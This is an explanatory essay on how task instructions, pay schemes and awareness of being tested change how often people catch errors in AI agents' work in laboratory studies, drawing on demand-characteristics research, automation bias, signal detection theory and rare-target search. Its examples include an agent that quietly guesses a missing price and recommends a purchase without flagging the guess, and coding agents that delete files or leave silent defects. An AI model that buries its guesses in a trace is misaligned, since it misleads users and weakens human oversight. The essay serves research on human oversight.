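# How instructions, payment and test framing change error checking in laboratory studies of AI agent oversight

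## What a laboratory study of agent oversight measures

Laboratory studies of AI agent oversight measure how often people notice mistakes in work that an AI agent has done for them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, files or websites. For example, a coding agent writes and runs a program, and a computer-use agent operates a web browser by clicking links and filling in forms. In a typical study, researchers show participants an agent's work that contains known errors and count how many of them the participants notice.

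A laboratory study measures the percentage of mistakes that participants catch, which may differ from the chance that a user would catch the same mistake on an ordinary day. Many researchers tell participants that their job is to judge correctness, some pay for accuracy, and except in covert studies the participants know they are being studied. Any of these could change how hard people look and how readily they call something wrong.

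### What a trace shows and what a user can do with it

Most agent interfaces show the user a trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasoning and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used Magentic-UI, an interface for a computer-use agent. Its trace contains the plan, a short text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser at regular intervals. For coding agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists tool calls (requests the agent sends to other programs, for example to run a test), their results, and a running commentary in ordinary language.

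The user can read the agent's trace and test the result by running the code or opening the website herself. In Magentic-UI she can also edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible steps. If something looks wrong, she can stop the agent or have it redo the work.

Checking an agent's work takes effort. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that interfaces increasingly provide raw traces. A raw trace lists events in order but doesn't relate them to what the user asked for, so the user has to reconstruct the context before spotting a failure.

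Checking means any action a person takes to find out whether the agent's work is right, even if the action fails. Reading ten screenshots counts as checking, and so does typing "are you sure?" to the agent.

### One task in two settings

In an invented example, a mother asks an agent whether her family, two adults and a child, should buy an annual museum pass or pay at the door for four visits. The agent finds that the family pass costs $200 and an adult ticket $20. It does not find the child's price, so it estimates $15 and calculates a total of $220 for the four visits. In its final answer, it recommends the pass and says the family will save $20. The estimate appears some way down the trace. The museum actually charges $5 for a child, so four visits would cost $180, which is $20 less than the pass.

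A mother at home might use an AI agent to buy museum passes. She has dinner to make, so she glances at the total, which looks about right, and pays. She may never learn that the agent guessed the child's price, and nobody records whether she checked it.

Now she sits at a researcher's computer with the same question, answer and trace. The screen also has a form with the question "Is this result correct?", a choice of yes or no, a scale for her confidence and a box for her reasons. A timer turns red after five minutes. She has no museum visit to plan and nothing else to do, so she opens the trace, works through the arithmetic and perhaps finds the estimate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a similar form and timer in their controlled study. The museum example is a simplified version of an aquarium task from their earlier work, in which the agent estimated the youth price in six of the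 twelve completed runs.

If she finds the guess in the laboratory, that is good evidence that a person can find it in five minutes when asked to, but much weaker evidence that she would have found it at home.

### What differs between the laboratory and ordinary use

Economists have long worried about the gap between laboratory and real-world behavior. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) modeled people's choices as depending on money, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, and how researchers select participants and tasks. They studied social preferences, so we can infer little about error checking from the size of any effect they report. But these factors apply well enough to agent oversight, where laboratory studies differ from real use in six ways: the stated task, expected error rate, reward, observer,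 stakes, and competing work.

The stated task is probably the most obvious influence on error checking in these studies. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI systems that produce plausible but false information. They point out that ordinary users are trying to get something done and are seldom evaluating accuracy. They split the user's response into skepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Asking participants "Is this result correct?" already tells them that the answer may need checking, so a study built around that question can measure how well people verify but not how often they would have thought to do so unprompted.

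Study participants and home users also expect different error rates. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the outputs were wrong. Researchers have a practical reason to use high rates, since a participant who sees four outputs in an hour would probably see no errors if only one in a hundred were wrong. Many therefore use seeded errors, which they place in the material themselves, while others select genuine failures from an agent's past runs. A user at home has usually seen a run of good answers and expects the next one to be good too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom described checking a system's output at first, then letting it work on its own once it seemed to be doing a good job.

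Differences in rewards and stakes have a less obvious effect, since they could make people check more or less in the laboratory than at home. The mother at home gains or loses $20 by her decision, and checking takes time from her evening. In the laboratory she has already set aside the hour, so she gives up little by checking, but a mistake loses her no money unless the researchers pay for correct answers. Losses in ordinary use can far exceed $20, as when a coding agent deletes files from a live project. Participants rarely face comparable losses because researchers cannot ethically allow them.

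Testers may also behave differently because they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the result of a study that the company, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, commissioned from a research vendor. The 1,053 paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Concealing the behaviour removes one cue, but a tester who knows she is being evaluated may still try to do well at whatever she supposes the test to be. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics.

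Laboratories are designed to exclude competing work, which makes it easy to overlook. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background. Employees of a technology firm who tried Magentic-UI told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they would want to leave the agent running, do other things, and come back to review.

The choice of participants and material can also distort a study's results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure human reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and that about a third simulated the AI instead of running a real one. These limits are serious, but they are separate from instructions, pay and test framing, because what a study tells participants could change their behaviour even if it recruited exactly the right people.

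Each of the six differences raises a question for experiments to settle. A warning that errors exist might make people better at finding them, or only quicker to object. Payment for accuracy might make people read more closely, or only click more. People who know they are being tested might stay alert for the whole session, or settle into a routine after twenty minutes.

### Detection rates and false alarms

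The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs or unwanted actions that a person recognises as wrong. A false alarm is a correct output or action that a person reports as wrong. The detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a participant who marked everything as wrong would score 100% without checking any of the agent's work. Comparisons with ordinary use need both figures because an instruction to look for errors could raise both.

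Researchers can almost never calculate a detection rate from ordinary use, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Users treat the two kinds of request very differently, but we can't tell from these figures how many dangerous actions they approved, since most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says.

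In the vendor's study, the researchers knew which prompt should be refused because they had replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic published the figure to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers worked in a special test environment, and they might have refused more or less often on their own projects.

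### Automation bias

People made this kind of mistake with automated systems long before AI agents existed. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself, and making errors when the cue is wrong or missing. These can be omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automated aid did not flag, or commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without consulting other information or despite information that contradicts it.

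*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task that required responses to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that their other instruments were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

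Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not explain why they followed it into mistakes.

In the museum case, the mother makes an omission error if the final answer does not mention the estimated price and she never looks for it. She makes a commission error if she buys the pass on the agent's recommendation even though a screenshot in the trace shows the $5 child ticket. The flight task is only partly comparable, because Skitka's students had independent instruments in view and knew they could trust them, whereas much of what a user sees in a trace, especially the commentary and summaries, comes from the agent being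 checked.

### More checking need not mean more detection

Dissanayake and colleagues give good reason to doubt that researchers can infer error detection from the number of checks people make. After their interviews, they had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which was a planted error that did not trip the automatic checks participants were required to run before submitting their work. Participants did some checking beyond this required step in 65 of the 71 usable attempts at these tasks, but fixed the defect in 28 of the 71.

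Attempts to find and fix the defect failed at several stages. In 23 attempts the extra checking stayed generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 attempts the participant examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and 35 of these produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants overlooked the defect in five of those 35 and recognised it in the other 30, then fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, whereas testing a cancelled charge would have seemed careful but revealed nothing.

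Along this main route the detection rate is a product of three shares:

detection rate = share of outputs checked × share of checks that produce revealing evidence × share of that evidence correctly read

With the study's numbers, the product is 65/71 × 35/65 × 30/35 = 30/71, or about 42%. The first share was already above 90%, so pressing these participants to check more often could have added little. That share may be far lower in ordinary use. If the same people had checked only a third of the outputs, but equally well, the product would have been about 15%. This figure is only an illustration, because people who check rarely presumably choose outputs that look suspicious, although silent defects don't make an output look suspicious.

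Checking can also become more effective without becoming more frequent. Participants did the tasks in two rounds and saw their first-round results before starting the second. They made extra checks in about 92% of silent-defect attempts in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice, the feedback, or a new suspicion about the researchers' aims could explain the improvement.

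Some of the behavior in this laboratory looks much like ordinary work. One participant assumed that his solution was correct because the automatic checks had passed, although the instructions had explained that these covered only basic functionality. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their use of software agents and found the same shortcut of treating test results as guarantees that the code was right. This similarity doesn't show that people take the shortcut equally often in both settings.

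### The question in precise form

How much higher or lower is the detection rate in a laboratory study than in ordinary use because of what participants were told, paid or led to expect? This comparison assumes the same person, agent, mistake and interface in both settings, so that only the instructions, payment and expectations vary.

A laboratory study can overstate or understate how much people check an agent's work in everyday life, and both biases can occur in the same study. Several participants in the Magentic-UI work said they would not put as much effort into checking in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after the first round of programming tasks and checked more thoroughly from then on. Another reported putting in less effort than serious work would deserve because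 the tasks "felt low stakes".

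## Demand characteristics and how large their effects are

The programmer who began to suspect "a trap in the questions" was trying to work out what the researchers wanted. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that most participants do this. He thought that people who volunteer for research hope it will be useful to science and so want to be good subjects. They look for the experiment's true purpose and then respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can infer the hypothesis, including campus rumors, the way the researcher recruited them, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment, any student will realise that the scores are supposed to change.

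### Orne's demonstrations

Orne wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter, so he needed a task that people would refuse or soon abandon without hypnosis. He tried giving each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits and telling them to add every pair of neighbouring numbers, which took 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. In a more frustrating version, participants picked up a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still kept going for several hours. Afterwards, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

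Reading a long trace is also dull work, and these results suggest that people might do far more of it for a researcher than they would at home. But Orne called these tests highly informal, with only three or four people in each group, and nobody did the sums outside an experiment for comparison. He did compare the two settings using push-ups. When he asked acquaintances to do him a favor and then requested five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

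The sums and push-ups show that participants obey instructions, which is different from guessing what a researcher hopes to find. Another of Orne's experiments tested the effect of cues more directly. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Nobody underwent sensory deprivation, but for one group the researchers added cues that suggested it, including a red panic button. They gave the ten people in the other group no button and told them they were control subjects. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% level.

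In a study of agent oversight, what a good subject would do depends on what she thinks the researchers want. She would try to find the errors if she thinks the researchers have designed a clearer trace and hope it works, but would miss some if she thinks they want to show that people trust AI too much. Orne also suspected that cues have the most effect when they are not too obvious, because participants who see exactly what the researcher expects may try especially hard to be honest.

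### Related effects

Researchers often confuse demand characteristics with other ways a study can change behavior. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish them from the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being observed, and from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good, whether or not the researcher hopes for them.

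The psychologist Robert Rosenthal showed in the 1960s that experimenters who expect a certain result can unwittingly influence participants towards it, an effect called experimenter expectancy. Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, point out that an experimenter's nonverbal behavior can have this effect even if participants never form an idea of the hypothesis. Evaluation apprehension is participants' worry that the researcher will think badly of their abilities.

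Each of these could affect the mother from the museum example when she sits at the researcher's computer:

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Demand characteristics | The question "Is this result correct?" makes her think the study is about finding planted errors, so she looks for one. |
| Hawthorne effect | She knows that the software records her clicks, so she opens more screenshots than usual without having any idea what the study is about. |
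| Experimenter expectancy | The researcher knows where the estimated price is and goes quiet when she reaches it, so she reads that line again. |
| Evaluation apprehension | She doesn't want to look careless, so she does the arithmetic twice. |
| Social desirability | When the researcher asks how often she checks an agent's work at home, she says "usually" because it sounds responsible. |

A precaution against one of these effects may not prevent the others. Anthropic's testers, for example, did not know the topic of the study but did know about the evaluation. Running the whole study on a computer reduces the influence of the experimenter's manner, but Klein and colleagues note that participants may still conform to expectations they pick up from the program.

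How much a demand effect matters also depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who only want to know which of two traces is better can tolerate an effect that raises checking equally for both. The same effect would bias an estimate of how often people catch errors in ordinary use.

### Is an instruction to find errors a demand characteristic?

In many oversight studies, researchers ask participants to judge whether the agent's work is right, so participants don't have to guess that they should look for errors. There is a good case that this request is not a demand characteristic. In their review, *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) excluded studies of overt instructions to change behavior because they regarded such instructions as equivalent to an intervention. They note that Orne's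 idea originally concerned what participants thought researchers wanted, not what researchers told them to do.

On this view, the participant who answers "Is this result correct?" is doing a different task from the mother at home. The participant's detection rate is a fair measure of how well people do that task. It might carry over well to an employee whose job is to review agents' work, since her employer has given her much the same instruction. The figure isn't biased, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of ordinary use.

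Orne's definition supports the opposite answer, since it covers explicit as well as implicit communications during the experiment. An instruction to find errors also suggests to participants that there are errors to find and that finding them will please the researchers. A participant who wants to be useful might then report doubtful items as wrong, or search more thoroughly than a professional reviewer would on an ordinary day. If so, the detection rate could be misleading even as a measure of reviewing. To find out how much the instruction contributes, researchers would need a comparison group without it and a count of false alarms in both groups.

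The disagreement matters less once we know where someone wants to apply the result. The instruction is part of the task if people in that setting work under a similar one, and a source of error if they don't. In either case, it produces instructed error-seeking, which is checking that people do because a study told them to look for errors or told them that errors exist. Concealing the hypothesis cannot remove this checking, so researchers would have to set a different task, such as deciding whether to buy the museum pass.

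Even with an open instruction such as "Is this result correct?", participants have to guess how many screenshots to open and when to stop. In the museum example, they may infer from the timer that five minutes is about the right amount of effort, and from the box for reasons that a quick glance is not enough.

### What a demand effect needs

A cue can change a participant's behavior only if she notices it, wants to act on it and is able to. Corneille and Lush give a version of these conditions in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, where participants must be aware of the hypothesis, be motivated to comply and have a strategy for responding.

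Participants who want to change their behaviour in response to a cue might not know how, as an experiment on AI-assisted writing illustrates. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The warning did not explain what such a tool looks for, so even writers who cared about it would have had little idea what to change. On a scale where 1 means that the submission is an exact copy of a chatbot message, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. With so few writers, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the warned writers may not have cared about the warning.

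Checking is unusually easy for a demand effect to change, because participants who want to check more know how, and anyone who can open a trace can read more of it with only extra effort. McCambridge and colleagues' review included only outcomes that participants could control and excluded test performance. Checking fits that criterion, whereas detecting errors is closer to test performance, because a person can try hard and still fail.

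Some of the extra checking in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and a stronger wish to please the researchers would probably have led to more reruns. But to expose the billing program that ignored refunds, a participant had to think of entering a refund, which takes more than motivation. The museum error is different because anyone who reads far enough in the trace will come to the estimated price. We should therefore expect demand effects to raise detection more for errors that take patience to find than for errors that take insight.

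A helpful participant can also simply call more of the agent's work wrong, which takes no skill and raises false alarms along with detections.

### How large the effects are

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied explicit cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). Here g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

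The effects vary widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which we would expect a new study's effect to fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89, so a cue might produce a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate shift away from it. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. If they follow a normal curve, about one in four would go against the hypothesis.

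These figures do not translate directly into detection rates, but an invented example gives a sense of their scale. Suppose 40% of people would catch a certain error without a cue, and the cue shifts a normally distributed tendency to catch it. A shift of 0.21 standard deviations would raise the detection rate to about 48%, a shift of 0.89 would raise it to about 74%, and a shift of −0.46 would lower it to about 24%.

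Mummolo and Peterson provide some of the most reassuring evidence. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, respondents chose between news items from different outlets. Before the choice, some respondents read that people were expected to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party, while others read nothing about the purpose. In one survey, a further group read the opposite prediction. Telling respondents the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it later, but did not make the results conform to it.

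Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about five in another, though the smaller increase was borderline significant. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers concluded that most respondents are largely unable to produce a demand effect, even when they have a reason to.

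More recent experiments mostly agree. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, a 2025 preprint, 2,254 people played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they behaved. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) put strong pressure on participants in opposite directions, both in a laboratory and online, and found very limited responses, but the pressure could create a false effect in large online samples where the true difference was zero. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of work in experimental economics, advises that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that researchers can use techniques to bound their size where doubts remain.

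Most of these participants never met a researcher. Mummolo and Peterson note that theory predicts the weakest demand effects in automated experiments, because the main cues in a laboratory come from direct contact with the experimenter. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, but this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. An oversight study with a friendly researcher in the room may therefore produce stronger demand effects than an online survey.

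There is little evidence from outside laboratories. McCambridge and colleagues screened 3,505 references and found seven eligible studies, only one of them experimental. In a furniture factory, productivity rose briefly after the researchers announced their study to the workers. In a corrections unit for young offenders, three of four observed behaviors changed when the residents learned that someone was watching them. Both studies were small and poorly controlled, and the effects they describe are closer to the Hawthorne effect than to the effects of guessing a hypothesis. Three later studies of students' drinking and eating found no sign that demand characteristics had distorted what the students reported. The reviewers concluded that the studies establish little firmly, and recommended that researchers stop using the term "demand characteristics" without qualification.

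### The placebo effect of AI

Researchers' descriptions of an AI system can also affect a study by changing what participants believe the system does for them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words and falsely told some of them that a system would adapt the difficulty to suit them. In the first experiment, everyone got the same 20 puzzles. One group expected no adaptation, another expected the difficulty to follow their errors, and a third believed that an AI was judging their stress through the webcam.

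After exclusions, the analysis covered 255 people. Those who expected the difficulty to adapt to their errors gave higher predictions of their own performance than people with no adaptation did, and higher ratings of it afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on the predictions or the later ratings. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed AI, and the webcam story did raise their ratings of their own performance. The number of errors did not differ significantly in either experiment.

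This pattern fits the chain described above, since participants can easily rate themselves higher, but believing in an AI doesn't help them unscramble words. However, the ratings may not reflect sincere belief. Participants read all three descriptions, learned which group they were in, and then had to say whether they would do better than the other groups. Some may have given the answer that the descriptions seemed to suggest.

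These experiments give oversight researchers reason to be wary of what participants say about their own checking after a researcher has praised the agent or its interface. The puzzle results are weaker evidence about what errors participants would catch, because the participants had no AI output to check, and someone who believes an agent is very capable might check it less.

### Do small effects on answers reassure us about checking?

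If disclosing a hypothesis barely changes survey results, it is tempting to conclude that the wording of an oversight study barely changes checking. There are several reasons to resist this conclusion, and one of them is arithmetical. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether disclosure changed the difference between two experimental conditions:

effect of disclosure = (treatment − control, with disclosure) − (treatment − control, without disclosure)

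In a hypothetical study, people catch 30% of errors with an old trace and 40% with a new one. When the researchers reveal that the study is about catching errors, the rates rise to 50% and 60%. By this formula, the effect of disclosure is zero because the new trace is still ten points better, even though both rates rose by 20 points. The survey results therefore give good reason to trust comparisons between interfaces, but we can't infer from them whether the detection rates themselves would hold in ordinary use.

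The survey respondents also faced a harder problem than someone checking an agent's work. They saw only one version of the material, so to help the researchers they had to work out what the other versions contained and which answer would produce the predicted difference. Among those who received no information, only 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list. A participant who is asked whether a trace is correct can easily see that the researchers want her to read it carefully.

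A participant who checks an agent's trace can also please the researcher more easily. She only has to spend time reading more of it, whereas a survey respondent may have to misstate her opinion and a player in the sharing game may have to give away money.

Mummolo and Peterson mention an exception that closely resembles error checking. In an experiment by other researchers, people were paid to copyedit text that they believed came from a new software company's website. Mummolo and Peterson accept that the number of errors corrected was a valid measure only if participants thought they were doing real work. They don't test this claim, but it shows that their confidence about surveys did not extend to every kind of task.

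A skeptic about demand effects can reasonably reply that paid participants try to save effort. An online worker on a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly. Many of the survey respondents could not identify a hypothesis they had read a few minutes earlier, so they seem unlikely to study a long trace to please a researcher. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse the dangerous command, although they knew about the evaluation. Orne's contrary evidence, that participants will work tirelessly, comes from a handful of people doing sums more than sixty years ago.

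The reply makes it hard to believe that every laboratory study greatly inflates checking. It is weaker evidence that the inflation is small, because a low detection rate under evaluation could still be higher than the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's figure has no comparison group of people who did not know they were being evaluated. The argument about saving effort also fits online workers better than employees or students who have booked an hour with a researcher and gain little by finishing early. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the cue itself and record how much of the trace people read and how many errors and false alarms they report.

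## Expected error rates, payment and the decision to check

Even participants who want to save effort will check an agent's work if they think it is worth the trouble, which depends largely on how often they expect the agent to be wrong and what they gain by finding out. A laboratory study usually changes both. In a simple model, participants first decide whether to check the work and, after looking at it, whether to call it wrong. The numbers illustrating the model are invented.

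### Whether to check

Suppose a programmer has asked a coding agent for a small change to her program. Reviewing the change takes her three minutes. If she lets an error through, she will later lose an hour finding and repairing it. Her reviews reveal an error seven times out of ten when there is one. A review is worth her time when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the error rate she believes in, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the time a check takes. With d = 0.7, L = 60 minutes and c = 3 minutes, the threshold is 3 / (0.7 × 60), so she should review the change only if she thinks more than 7.1% of the agent's changes are wrong.

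If a user believes that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, she expects a review to save 0.84 minutes on average. The review takes three minutes, so she skips it. If someone tells her that the agent is wrong half the time, she expects the same review to save 21 minutes on average, and she does it every time. Her decision changes because of her belief about the error rate, not because she has become more skilled or conscientious. A user who believes the rate is 2% therefore still skips the review when the agent is actually wrong 10% of the time.

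The laboratory also changes L and c. When participants are paid a flat fee, L is zero in money terms, so the inequality predicts that they won't check at all. Many do, so a wish to help the researchers or to avoid looking careless probably replaces the lost hour as their reason to check.

The cost of checking depends on whether the participant can leave early. An online worker who can leave when she finishes, and could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, gives up 60 cents by spending three minutes checking. If she earns a $1 bonus for avoiding a mistake, checking is worthwhile only if she expects more than 86% of the outputs to be wrong. A participant who has to stay for the full hour gives up almost nothing by checking, so the same bonus could make it worthwhile even if she expects very few errors.

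### When to call the work wrong

The programmer is often still unsure after a review whether the code is correct. Signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgments, represents the evidence as a level of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap because some correct code looks odd and some faulty code looks fine.

Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones. In the model, it is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much suspicion a person needs before calling an output wrong. A clearer trace or more expertise can raise sensitivity, which allows more detections without more false alarms, while lowering the criterion increases both detections and false alarms.

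The best criterion depends on the error rate and on the consequences of each kind of answer. The programmer should call the output wrong when its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were correct, exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × ((value of correct acceptance + cost of false alarm) / (value of detection + cost of miss))

The left-hand factor is the odds that an output is correct. The right-hand factor compares what she stands to gain or lose when the output is correct with what she stands to gain or lose when it is wrong.

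The table applies this formula to a person with a sensitivity of 2. It assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, and that all payoffs are 1 except where the reward for a detection is 9.

| Error rate | Reward for a detection | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |
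| 50% | 9 | 0.2 | 96% | 42% |
| 2% | 9 | 9.8 | 44% | 1.6% |

At a 2% error rate, catching 17% of errors rather than 84% is the best policy for these payoffs, though it may look like carelessness. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong. If the checker kept the criterion that suits a 50% error rate, she would catch about 17 of them but reject about 156 correct outputs. With the stricter criterion, she catches only three or four errors and rejects one or two correct outputs.

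The same person could therefore catch 84% of errors in a laboratory and 17% in ordinary use, even if she checked every output in both. If she skipped most checks in ordinary use, she would catch fewer than 17% of errors there.

### What each kind of pay rewards

The model also gives a participant's earnings from reading the trace under different payment schemes. The table compares the most she can earn per output if she reads the trace, again with a sensitivity of 2, and if she answers without reading it.

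| Payment | Best answer without reading | Gain from reading, 50% wrong | Gain from reading, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Any | None | None |
| $1 for each correct judgment | Either at 50%, "correct" at 2% | 34 cents | 0.2 cents |
| $1 for each detection | "Wrong" every time | None | None |
| $1 for each detection, minus $1 for each false alarm | Either at 50%, "correct" at 2% | 34 cents | 0.2 cents |

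Pay for accuracy gives participants little reason to check unless they expect many errors. If half of the outputs are wrong, participants earn 50 cents per output by guessing and 84 cents by reading. If 2% are wrong, they already earn 98 cents by accepting everything, and careful reading adds about a fifth of a cent. Accuracy pay may therefore encourage far more checking in laboratory studies with many seeded errors than it would in ordinary use.

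Paying people only for the errors they detect rewards them for calling every output wrong. A fine for false alarms removes this problem. If the fine equals the reward, the incentive is the same as with pay for accuracy, because a right answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one under both schemes. When only 2% of outputs are wrong, the reward for a detection would have to be 49 times the fine to make the 50% criterion worthwhile.

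Actual payment schemes often combine more than one incentive. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people who judged AI answers earned more for accurate judgments, but the researchers could also cut their pay if they responded very quickly or barely varied their ratings. Participants who were sure of an answer after a few seconds therefore had a reason to keep looking at it. It would be hard to tell how much of their care came from the reward for accuracy and how much from the penalty for haste.

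### What happens when errors are rare

Research on visual search supports the prediction that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues published an influential demonstration of this effect in 2005, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits them as the first in visual cognition to explore it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them.

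False alarms usually rise when misses fall, as expected if people are adjusting their criterion. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgments reduced most kinds of error but not these misses, because most of the group made the same mistake. Adding a second or third reviewer to an agent's work might fail to reduce misses for the same reason.

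Breast screening offers a rare comparison between laboratory and ordinary work. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half of the images in a standard laboratory search contain a target. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that they raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

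The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic.

These figures allow a rough test of the payoff formula. Under the same assumptions as before, the radiologists' criterion was about 0.4 standard deviations stricter in the clinic than in the laboratory. The formula predicts a shift in that direction, but with unchanged payoffs the shift should be about three standard deviations. Their sensitivity also appears to have been higher in the laboratory, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic, so they may have searched more effectively there as well as being more willing to report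 what they saw.

The 18-point gap in misses reflects every difference between the two settings, so the rarity of cancer might not explain all of it. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because they would expect people to try harder for apparently real patients. But they could not separate the effect of rarity from that of motivation. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory would take too long.

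The size of this gap may also be different for AI agents. A radiologist must look at every mammogram, but a user can accept an agent's work without opening the trace, so expecting few errors might reduce detection even more in agent oversight. But some agent errors are unmistakable once a user reaches them, and a stricter criterion would make little difference for those errors.

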